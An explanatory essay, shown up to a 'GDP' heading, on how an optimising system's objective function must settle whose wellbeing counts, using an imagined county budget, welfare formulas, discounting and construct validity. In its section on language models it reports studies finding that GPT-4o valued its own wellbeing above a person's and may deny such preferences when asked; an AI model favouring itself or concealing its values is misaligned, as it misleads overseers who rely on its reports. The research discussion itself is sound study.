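# Whose wellbeing should a machine optimise when data cannot fully capture the health of a society?

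## What must a machine be told before it can optimise wellbeing?

Wellbeing is how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Philosophers have disagreed about what it consists of since Plato, and since the 1930s economists have written formulas that combine many people's wellbeing into a single score for a society. The same questions now come up in computing, because software ranks the posts people read and helps officials choose who gets into an aid programme. To make such software serve a society, someone has to define what serving it means in a form a computer can evaluate. That definition has to rely on data, which record only part of how a society is doing.

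The council of an imagined county with 50,000 residents lets an automated system divide the yearly budget among clinics, roads, schools and meeting places such as libraries and village halls. The system forecasts the results of each possible division and computes a score for it, and the council adopts the division with the highest score. The rule that produces the score is the *objective function*. Its inputs have to be numbers, such as life expectancy, exam results or average journey times. Each of these is an *indicator*, a quantity people measure as a sign of something they can't observe directly, as life expectancy is a sign of health. When the system raises an indicator in place of the thing people care about, the indicator is a *proxy*.

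The council presumably cares about *societal health*, the condition of the county as a whole. That includes how residents' lives are going and things they share, such as trust between neighbours and public offices that work. But before anyone can argue about whether the indicators track societal health, someone has to say what it means for even one resident's life to go well.

### Four accounts of wellbeing

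Consider Nell, who is 68, uses a wheelchair, has no car, and lives in a village whose hall closed before she moved there. When the county's survey asks about her mood, she truthfully answers that she feels fine most days. When it asks what she wants from the budget, she says she wants the council to resurface the road outside her house. Most weeks she speaks to nobody except the man who delivers her shopping.

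For a *hedonist*, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of an experience depended mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that measure Nell is doing well, and the county's money would do more good elsewhere. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, while they believed it was all real. Many people would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about more than how life feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry warns against dismissing hedonism on this case alone. A hedonist can reply that people who chase pleasure directly get less of it, so caring about actually writing a novel for its own sake is a good way to get more.

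According to the same entry, economists moved from pleasure to preferences because choices are easier to observe. Pleasure and pain are hard to observe, and even harder to compare between people. So economists came to treat a person's wellbeing as the satisfaction of her desires, and to infer those desires from her choices. On this view, the county should resurface the road because Nell wants it resurfaced.

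This account handles the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel hasn't got what she wants if she merely believes she wrote one. But the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing, and causes a strong craving for another dose every morning. Anyone who simply adds up satisfied desires has to count each dose as an improvement in the addict's life. This is a practical problem for an automated system that scores satisfied desires, because it could raise its score by producing desires that are easy to satisfy. Giving priority to desires about one's whole life handles the drug case, since most people would rather not be addicts, but it doesn't solve the problem of ignorance. An orphan who grew up in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what working outside as a cook or gardener would be like, and his life might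 have gone better outside. Nell's desires may be similarly uninformed, because she has never seen her village with its hall open.

The usual fix is to count what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The county would then need to know what Nell would want in circumstances she has never been in, and no survey records that. The fix also changes the theory more than it seems to. If Nell doesn't want a hall now, opening one satisfies none of her actual desires, and anyone who insists that it benefits her anyway has begun to accept that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

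On the *objective list* account, some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Friendship and knowledge are typical entries, and on most such lists Nell is badly off, so the county should reopen the hall. Critics call the account elitist because somebody has to write the list for everybody else. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid view, in which an item on the list benefits a person only when she also enjoys it or wants it. Others point out that believing friendship is good for Nell doesn't commit the council to pushing her into a lunch club, because how well her life is going is a separate question from what the council may do about it.

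The fourth account began with the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. It judges a life by *capabilities*, the real opportunities to do and be various things, such as eating well or seeing friends. What someone can do with a given resource depends on her body and her surroundings. Sen's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells it, challenges both resources and pleasure as measures. If a disabled person and an able-bodied person have the same income, the disabled person can do less with it and has to spend part of it on a wheelchair, so equal resources hide an inequality. If the disabled person is easy to please and the able-bodied person is hard to please, equalising pleasure sends the extra money to the able-bodied person.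 Sen also documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. Nell's cheerful survey answers could be a case of this, or she could simply be cheerful.

If the county reopens a hall three miles away, up a flight of steps, its spending figures improve but Nell's capabilities don't change. She needs a ramp and a level path, paid for partly from the roads budget. Whether she then goes to the hall is up to her, since a capability is an opportunity. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities and holds that a decent political order secures a minimum of each for everyone, while Sen declines to fix a list and leaves the selection and weights to public reasoning in each society. A programmer could turn Nussbaum's list into spreadsheet columns now, but would have to wait for that public reasoning before doing the same with Sen's version.

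Based on the same facts about Nell, the county would spend the money on other people, the road, the hall, or the ramp and path, depending on which of the four accounts it used. Better data would help the county apply the account it chose, but would not determine which one it should choose.

### What the formula requires someone to know

Suppose the council settles on an account anyway. It still has 50,000 lives and one budget. A *social welfare function* (economists usually say "welfare" for wellbeing) is a formula that takes everyone's wellbeing and returns one score for society:

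W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The letter *n* is the number of people who count, so setting it requires deciding whether to include commuters, children and people not yet born. Each *uᵢ* is the wellbeing of person *i*. Giving it a value requires an account of what wellbeing is and a way to measure it. It also requires a forecast, because the system compares budgets that the county has never tried and needs Nell's wellbeing under each one. Someone must also choose a period, since wellbeing can mean how life is going this year or how a whole life goes. Some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when the total wellbeing is the same.

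*W* is the rule for combining the values. It could add them all up or use only the worst-off person's, and these two rules can select different budgets. Each rule also needs some way of comparing people. To find the worst-off person, the county has to know that a score of six for Nell and a score of six for her neighbour describe lives that go equally well. Adding requires only that a gain of one point mean as much for Nell as for her neighbour. If Nell's whole scale started ten points higher, every budget's total would rise by ten points and the same budget would still have the highest total.

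Trust between neighbours can affect the score only by raising or lowering some person's *u*, because it has no term of its own in the brackets. People who accept *welfarism*, the view that only wellbeing is ultimately valuable, will think this is right. Anyone who thinks an honest county is better than a corrupt one, even if no one's life goes better for it, needs to add a term to the formula. Societal health as the council understands it may therefore include things that W could not express even with complete data.

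A developer might hope to avoid all this by never writing a welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that developers whose models deal with people have usually written one without noticing. They define welfare as a weighted average:

welfare(π; w) = E[ w(x) · u(x, y; π) ]

Here π is the policy that determines who gets what, *x* describes a person, *y* is the outcome that a model tries to predict for that person, *u* is how much the person benefits under the policy, *w(x)* is the weight that a planner chooses for people like *x*, and E is the average over the population. Developers ordinarily train a model to make as many correct predictions as possible. The model's accuracy is the same formula with *u* equal to 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and with *w* equal to 1 for everybody. The developer has therefore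 assumed that everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and that all those gains weigh the same. Almost any average over people can be written this way, so the formula shows that there is a value judgement but not whether it is a bad one. Equal weights may well be right for the county, but the council should know that it chose them.

### Baum's three decisions

If choosing a goal is this contentious, designers may prefer to let the system learn it from society. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines two such proposals. In "coherent extrapolated volition", proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. In "bottom-up" ethics, a system learns its values from the people it deals with, roughly as a child does. These proposals appeal partly on grounds of fairness, since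 programmers have no special right to impose their views on everyone else. Baum suspects they also appeal because some designers would rather not think about ethics.

Baum objects that a society has many possible aggregate views, rather than a single one for a machine to discover, and that the view a system arrives at depends on three decisions. *Standing* is the decision about who is included. Baum mostly means whose ethical views the system takes into account, but he notes that a designer who maximises welfare without consulting people's views must still decide whose welfare counts, and faces much the same choices. *Measurement* is the procedure that turns each person's views into data. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines the data into one verdict.

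Baum's examples show that choosing how to measure people's values is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. An environmentalist may drive fast, so a self-driving car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and there is some case for saying that either captures her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The yearly rates range from −6%, where a later gain is worth more than an immediate one, to infinity, where a later gain is worth nothing. A county that used a rate near the top of that range would patch potholes but never build a school, because the school's benefits would come too late to count for much. Some of the spread reflects what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods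 they used.

As an example of aggregation, he points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Those who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Probably nobody at Microsoft chose to weight users this way as a matter of principle, but Tay's design did so anyway.

Baum argues that designers can't hand these three decisions to the machine as well. A process that works out who should have a say has to take evidence from somebody, interpret it in some way, and combine it by some rule, so it can't start without answers about standing, measurement and aggregation. His example is the vote for women, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it. On this argument, asking the public can reduce how much designers impose on everyone else, but can't eliminate it.

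### Does later revision escape the argument?

Even if a council starts with a rough answer and a way to change it, that first answer affects who gets to make the changes. Suppose the first version gives a say to the county's 35,000 registered voters, who can admit new groups by majority vote at a yearly review. Some 3,000 seasonal farm workers live in the county from April to October and can't register, so their admission depends on the voters' goodwill and on a review procedure that the designers wrote. If the designers had started with everyone who slept in the county on a given night in June, the farm workers would have helped decide who stays on the list.

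Revision doesn't escape Baum's argument, because a rule for revising is itself an answer to the same three questions. But it does limit what follows from the argument. Baum establishes that some first answer is unavoidable, but not that it determines the last one. His own example suggests otherwise, since an all-male electorate did eventually vote to let women vote. If every sensible starting point led to the same place after enough reviews, the county would lose little more than some years by starting badly. Baum considers the related idea that superintelligent minds would all arrive at the same values, and replies that nobody can count on it in advance. That seems right, but the county only needs to be able to catch a bad first answer before it does lasting harm, which requires much less than full convergence.

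Whether an omission can be corrected later depends partly on who was left out. Women without votes could petition, march and argue with the men who had them, but future generations can't. It also depends on how soon the harm shows up in the data. The design researchers van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) observe in *Positive AI* that wellbeing changes slowly while optimisation cycles are fast. A system that divides the budget afresh each year could close every village hall before a survey of loneliness showed any change, and by then the volunteers who ran the halls would have moved on.

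There is still a good reason to want the reviews. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit imagine an operator who is a perfect altruist and wants only what society wants. They point out that if no democratic process exists to correct him, he becomes a dictator as soon as he misreads society's preferences or society changes its mind.

### Serving the operator and serving society

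The altruist is a limiting case in Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment, which they draw because writers on AI often speak of "our" goals without saying whose. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. It has *social alignment* when it pursues society's broader goals and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The gap between the two consists of *externalities*, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation.

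One of their examples shows that the kind of failure depends on what the operator wants. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If the result dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system a narrower goal than his own. If he knows and carries on, the failure is social, because the system is doing what its operator wants, even though the software could be identical in both cases. In the county, the operator is the council. A system that balances its budget by closing a clinic near the border may satisfy the council completely while patients from the next county lose their nearest doctor.

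Korinek and Balwit describe full social alignment as an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of all the options and operates the system itself, which they say is out of reach. Even in the ideal case, they have reservations about social welfare functions, which score outcomes and so tend to miss duties and prohibitions that many people regard as binding whatever the outcome. In practice, they propose a more modest standard, by which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the parts of a ranking on which people generally agree. People may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B and C compare. Human rights are a familiar case, since they rule some things out and leave the rest open.

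A partial ranking would settle some of the county's choices. Nearly everyone prefers a budget that keeps the clinics running to one that shuts them all. But most of a budget involves options that residents don't agree how to rank, such as another mile of good road or another evening a week at the library, and the partial ranking gives the system no guidance there. Korinek and Balwit leave these choices to governance, meaning the laws and institutions through which a society settles its disagreements. They also suggest extending the ranking by accepting near-universal agreement in place of unanimity. This is sensible, but it raises Baum's questions again, because someone has to decide whom to ask, how to ask them, and how many dissenters to overrule.

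### Systems that already face the problem

The county is imaginary, but developers of at least three kinds of system have already answered these questions, often by default. Feed ranking is the most familiar. When a company trains a feed for engagement, the people with standing are its users, the measurement is clicks and viewing time, and the aggregation is a total in which heavy users count most. People who never open the app but live with the politics it encourages aren't counted. Van der Maden and colleagues ask how services such as Netflix and TikTok could serve wellbeing better, including which parts of wellbeing matter there and how a company could turn people's feelings about using the service into a number it can track. They add that the remedy may lie outside the ranking model, in the autoplay setting or in the figures a company's board looks at.

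Public allocation is closest to the county. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school with money to help some students pass a graduation exam. The school trains a model on records of earlier students to predict which students the help will work for, and admits students accordingly. This maximises the number of successes but ignores who gets them. Some chosen students may decline, which leaves places empty, and competition for the remaining places favours students who are good at looking qualified. The records also don't show how much a particular student would gain from passing, which is the *u* that a welfare function needs.

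General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are the hardest case because they have no single task. Developers tune them to match human preferences, and Rosenfeld and Xu note that most research on this reduces those preferences to a single numerical reward, though some recent work uses several objectives. It is also unclear what should change when an assistant causes problems. If students use one to cheat, its developer could alter it or schools could write new rules for using it in class, and van der Maden and colleagues think new rules may sometimes be better. The county can start from its register of residents, but an assistant's developer knows only the account holders and has no list of the teachers, patients, employers and relatives affected by how they use it.

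## Whose wellbeing should count?

Before the county's system can score a budget, someone has to decide which *n* people the social welfare function includes. This decision gives standing to some people and withholds it from others. Standing can mean that a resident's wellbeing counts, so a gain or loss to her changes the score, or that her views count, so her opinions help decide what the score should measure.

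Whether someone's wellbeing should count is a separate question from whether she should have a say. A clinic can improve a newborn's wellbeing, but the newborn has no views about the budget. Conversely, a retired engineer who has moved abroad may still advise the council about its bridges, although the budget no longer affects his life. The distinction matters because people often treat a reason for denying someone a say as a reason for ignoring how her life goes. A four-year-old can't judge a budget, but that is no reason to leave her broken arm out of the clinic's figures.

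### Users, neighbours and foreigners

Suppose a developer offers the county a route-planning app that sends drivers through a village to avoid a traffic jam. The app has 100 users, who each gain 3 points of wellbeing. The 400 villagers don't use it, and each loses 1 point to noise and danger. If only users count, the app scores 100 × 3 = +300. If the villagers count too, it scores 300 − 400 = −100. Both scores use the same forecasts, which could be perfectly accurate.

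The developer might compromise by giving each villager a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The score is then 300 − 400*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is below 0.75. Someone who thinks non-users should count "a bit less" than customers would approve the app if they chose a weight of 0.7 and reject it if they chose 0.8.

Self-driving cars pose a similar choice between speed, which benefits the passengers, and saving energy, which benefits nearly everyone else. Baum cites a study in which the programming alone changed energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers, people outside it have no say in that choice.

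The best argument for counting only users is that people need agents who take their side. A lawyer who gave the other party's interests equal weight would be useless to her client. Users have also agreed to the service, and the developer knows something about them but would have to guess at everyone else's interests. But lawyers work under rules that protect the other party, such as the rule against lying to the court, and the villagers have no such protection unless someone writes similar rules for them. So the argument supports some partiality towards users, but falls far short of justifying zero weight for everyone else. It gives the council almost no reason to count only users, because the villagers are its residents too.

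It is harder to decide whether the council should count the wellbeing of people across the county border. The council has reason to put its own residents first, because they pay its taxes and can vote it out, and the neighbouring council has the same duty to its own people. This division might serve everyone reasonably well if every council had enough money. But a patient's pain doesn't depend on her address, and the neighbouring council may not have enough money.

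A system that counted everyone in the world equally would do much more than keep a clinic open for the neighbours. A pound usually does more for someone very poor, so it would probably send most of the county's budget overseas. Few people think a county council should do that. Many think it may help its own residents first but may not dump its sewage upstream of the next county. Giving outsiders less weight can't capture this view, because a sum treats a loss the council causes the same as an equal gain it fails to provide. The council would need a separate rule against doing harm.

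### Who decides who decides?

If the county put the question to a vote, someone would have to choose the first voters, as Baum points out. Democratic theorists call this the *boundary problem*.

The best-known answer is the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It explains why the villagers have a complaint about the app, and it would give patients from the next county a say over the clinic they use. But who is affected depends on what is decided. Those patients are affected only if the clinic closes, so the council would need to know the result of the vote before it could decide who votes. The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. A rival principle gives a say to those who must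 obey the decision. It is easier to apply and would include the county's seasonal farm workers, but not the patients from the next county.

An automated system already forecasts the effects of every budget, so it could list the people each one affects, but only those in its data. Someone would also have to choose how large an effect must be to give a person a say. Raising the threshold from one point to two, for example, would take away all 400 villagers' say about the app.

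The boundary problem is much less severe for wellbeing than for views. If the score is a sum, including someone whom no budget affects does no harm, because she adds the same amount to every total. A council unsure whether to count somebody's wellbeing can therefore include her and let the forecasts show whether it matters. With votes, an extra person with no stake can change the result. (The safe default does depend on the sum. Under a rule that looks only at the worst-off person, one desperately poor outsider would give every budget the same score.)

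### Children and people with cruel preferences

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude children because they are thought to lack the judgement to vote. Baum thinks exclusion may not harm children much as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in them. Leaving children out can still skew a system's values. For instance, young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people, which could matter for a chatbot that learns its values from the public.

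Parents are also less reliable stand-ins for their children when their interests conflict, such as when the county could close a small school to pay for a faster commuter road. Children are poor judges of some matters, such as pension contributions, but they know some things better than adults do. A ten-year-old is probably the best judge of whether the school bus is frightening.

Maximising total wellbeing can also reward cruelty. Suppose 50 travellers are camping on county land, and 600 residents dislike them enough to gain 1 point each if the council cuts off their water. Each traveller would lose 10 points. The total is 600 − 500 = +100, so a system that maximises the sum would cut off the water. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice from the sum. That would leave only the travellers' losses, for a total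 of −500.

The case for counting antisocial preferences is that pleasure matters whatever its source, and that a designer who removes the preferences he finds vile puts his own morality into what was supposed to be a measure of wellbeing. Baum raises a related worry about excluding antisocial *people*, as some democracies do when they take the vote away from convicted felons. Someone has to define who is antisocial, and the philosopher Michel Foucault documented how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries.

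Filtering preferences requires a narrower judgement than excluding people. The council can ignore a man's wish to see his neighbours go thirsty and still treat his diabetes. But it can't always tell which preferences to filter. One resident may want the camp gone because the generators keep her awake and another because he hates travellers, and both would tick the same box on a survey.

### Future generations

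Now suppose the county can build houses on a marsh. The residents gain 300 points of wellbeing now, and floods cost the people living there 1,000 points in a hundred years. Economists usually *discount* later effects, which means shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, the flood counts today as

1,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

At a discount rate of 1%, the cost is about 370 and the plan fails with a score of −70. At 3%, the cost is about 52 and the plan passes with +248. The plan passes at rates above roughly 1.2%, so two officials who agree about every fact can disagree about the marsh if one uses 1% and the other uses 3%.

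There are good reasons to discount money. A council can invest a pound now and have more later, and if people in a century are richer, an extra pound will matter less to them. A standard formula, which goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, splits the rate in two:

r = δ + ηg

Here *g* is how fast people's consumption grows, and η (eta) is how quickly an extra pound loses its value as they get richer. δ (delta) is *pure time preference*, a discount on wellbeing simply because it comes later. The county's 1,000 is already in points of wellbeing, so applying ηg to it would allow for future wealth twice. That leaves only δ, and Ramsey thought a positive δ was indefensible. A flooded home is as bad for someone born in 2100 as for someone alive today.

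A small δ can represent the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the flood. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year for this reason in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. At that rate the flood counts as about 905 points, and the plan fails badly.

Economists who prefer a higher discount rate make two main arguments. William Nordhaus held that the rate should match the returns people actually accept when they save and invest. That makes sense for deciding whether the county should build a flood wall or put the money in a fund, but it doesn't show that later suffering is less bad. The other argument is that, with no discount, it would be worth sacrificing 1,000 points now to gain one point a year for more than a thousand years. Every generation would then have to live in poverty for its descendants. This objection is serious, but the council could answer it by limiting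 what it asks of present residents, without treating later lives as less important.

Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. This is almost unavoidable, since people who don't exist have no preferences to report. But it doesn't settle whose wellbeing the present members should care about. The studies of time preference that Baum cites all measured people who were alive at the time, so a designer who took δ from one of them would be letting the living set the value of everyone else's lives.

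One remedy is to appoint a proxy for future people. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since its 2015 legislation, and the county could appoint someone similar to argue against the marsh houses. The proxy would still have to guess what people in a century will want and decide how many future people to speak for. Baum points out that the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. If everyone who lives in that time counts fully, they outnumber the living so heavily that any lasting effect on them should decide the matter. But nobody can forecast what this year's library budget will do in 500 years, and that uncertainty removes much of the imbalance even without discounting future wellbeing. The imbalance remains for choices with lasting and predictable results, such as burying nuclear waste. Some choices also change how many people will ever live, and theories that rank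 populations of different sizes run into impossibility results.

### Animals

The case for counting animals is that they can suffer, and suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it. Some philosophers reply that morality is an agreement among those who can keep agreements, which would exclude animals. But that would also exclude infants, and almost nobody wants to leave infants out.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to put a hen's life on the same scale as Nell's. Researchers can watch animals and scan their brains, but Baum notes that they then have to make sweeping assumptions about what the results mean. Sentience seems to diminish gradually across the animal kingdom, and the research he cites on fish is inconclusive. Because there are so many animals, small errors in how much each one counts can also have large effects. If the county contains a farm with 200,000 hens,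 the flock counts as much as 2,000 residents when each hen counts one hundredth as much as a person, and as much as 20,000 when each counts one tenth as much.

A council might reasonably leave hens out of the formula for this reason and rely on animal protection laws. But it should recognise that this gives hens a weight of zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a sentient animal. Baum gives the example of farm robots, which already manage livestock in some places. If they learn their values only from people, they could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also took account of the animals might find improvements that cost the farmer little, but they might also conclude that they should set the animals free.

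### AI systems

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some existing software may have wellbeing. The paper focuses on *language agents*, programs built around a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT) that also store observations, goals and plans as text. In one experiment, researchers ran a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plans.

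According to a popular philosophical theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to meet that definition. If it does, and if wellbeing is getting what one desires, then a successful party is good for the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that wellbeing of this kind doesn't require consciousness. They say the uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing is large enough to change how people should treat them, though they don't claim to have proved that any system has it.

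The argument depends on both the theory of desire and the theory of wellbeing, and each has serious opponents. Some philosophers think that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have it, in which case an agent that feels nothing desires nothing. Others would accept that the agent has desires but deny that satisfying them benefits it if it has no experiences. The agent's goal is also a sentence that researchers wrote in its description. If a satisfied goal is enough for wellbeing, a developer could raise the county's total by running a million agents whose only goal is to exist.

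Software can be copied, and a million agents with a weight of 0.05 each would count as much as all 50,000 residents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Baum cites, concludes that people shouldn't build machines that merit standing. Baum also sees a difficulty in excluding such machines, because refusing votes to a group on the grounds that it would win resembles the reasoning of apartheid. If some AI systems did merit a say, their numbers would be a poor reason to refuse it. For now, the council could give its software no vote and still decide not to treat it cruelly, if it found evidence about what cruelty to software would be.

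### What language models do when asked to trade lives

A council that asks a language model to help divide its budget may get answers to these questions without having asked them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what answers the models would give. They used 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to say which it preferred by replying only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then recorded how often the model chose each outcome. From these frequencies they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for every outcome, using a model in which

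P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. If these utilities correctly predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's choices are consistent with a single ranking. The fit improved as models got larger.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of people in each group X and fitted a curve:

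U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

They then looked for how many people in one group had the same utility to the model as a given number in another. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

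The curve deserves some suspicion because it can turn a slight preference for one nationality into a large exchange rate. If two groups have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. A rate of ten to one therefore needs a difference of only 2.3 times *a*. When a model's preferences depend little on how many people are in each group, *a* is small, so even a slight difference in *b* produces a large ratio. The figure of ten lives may therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as bias between nations.

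Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected to the forced choice. They asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, an unequal ranking returned. They concluded that the original result reflects the format of the questions more than any bias in the model.

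Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. They had already noticed that indifferent models tend to pick the same letter whatever order the options appear in. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, it changed letters to stay with the same option. Averaging over both orders turns repeated "A" answers into a tie, so pure indifference shouldn't produce a stable ranking of countries. GPT-4o most plausibly treats lives as equal when it can and consistently favours some countries when it has to choose. Calling this a willingness to sacrifice ten Americans goes too far, but the tendency could still do harm, since a system choosing which of two villages gets the only clinic has no neutral option.

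Several groups ran related tests on newer models in 2026. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

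Trhlik and colleagues' exchange rate is a ratio of two utilities, whereas *Utility Engineering* uses a ratio of lives, so the 2.47 doesn't directly correct the figure of ten. Their rate can also change sharply when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. But when they priced human lives against a fixed sum of money, the rate nearly doubled between settings. The earlier checks had covered translations, typing errors and unrelated software text, but not the effect of giving the model a different job.

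Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence more directly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4 did so throughout only 41.3% of the seven-step sequences, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 74.3%. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and it excludes outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as numbers of lives. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models simply have more coherent values.

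Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, again found consistent rankings of lives by nationality, religion and species, this time in seven models including GPT-5.4 mini. To test whether these rankings affect anything else a model does, they set the models writing tasks in a mock competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work from models that were simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the models don't secretly strive for the outcomes they rank highly. It is less reassuring for the county, because the council acts on the ranking behind the system's budget recommendations, whether or not the system strives for anything.

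Mazeika and colleagues proposed retraining models to match a citizens' assembly, and tried it on a small model. For each question, they used another language model to simulate an assembly of six Americans, with profiles drawn from US census data and each assigned at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. The retraining reduced political bias, but no real people took part in the assembly, and it included no simulated people from outside the United States.

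### What developers' rules say about everyone else

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat people outside the conversation. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes the *principals* whose instructions Claude follows, such as the user, from everyone else. If Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests, which is close to the lawyer's position. When a request might cause harm, Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, list preventing serious harm to users or others as one of its general goals.

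Rules like these protect outsiders from serious harm, but they don't specify how a model should add up small losses. The route-planning app could pass, since no villager loses more than one point. Listing animals' interests among the considerations also doesn't determine whether a model should count a hen as a tenth of a person or a hundredth.

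## What do indicators of a society's health miss?

Once the county has decided who counts, it needs a value of *u* for each of them, but nobody can directly observe how well a life is going. The council would start from statistics that governments already collect. The most influential are gross domestic product (GDP), the Human Development Index (HDI) and a survey question that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Social scientists have standard checks for whether such statistics measure what people think they measure.

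### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach explained these checks to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They use the term *construct* for something that people can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. People have to infer its value from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is named after.

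A measure also needs to be *reliable*, which means it gives about the same result as long as the construct stays the same. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a formula that rates teachers by their pupils' test results. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year. But a reliable measure can still be consistently wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same checks to language models that act as judges, links unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. Collecting more data tends to average out random errors but not systematic ones, so the council can't fix an invalid measure by surveying more people.

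Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, and one of their examples illustrates most of them. Some American health programmes give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Many looked for the patients with the greatest needs by using software that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Predicted cost has *face validity* as a measure of need, because sick people do cost more and so the results look plausible. It lacks *content validity*, which requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing else, because costs also depend on whether a patient can get care. *Discriminant validity* requires that a measure not vary with other things more than the construct does. One such model failed this test, since only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, although Black Americans are in worse health on average. The model also lacked *predictive validity*, which concerns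 whether a measure predicts related facts that didn't go into it, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other trusted measures of the same construct, and *hypothesis validity* if its results match what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct. *Consequential validity* depends on what happens when people use the measure, and in this case Black patients did not get help they needed.

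None of these can be settled by a simple check, and some constructs have no agreed meaning to test against. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over formulas for fairness are disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes them harder for outsiders to join. The same is true of wellbeing. A hedonist and a capability theorist could agree on all the data in a survey of Nell's moods but disagree about whether the survey is a valid measure of her wellbeing.

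### GDP

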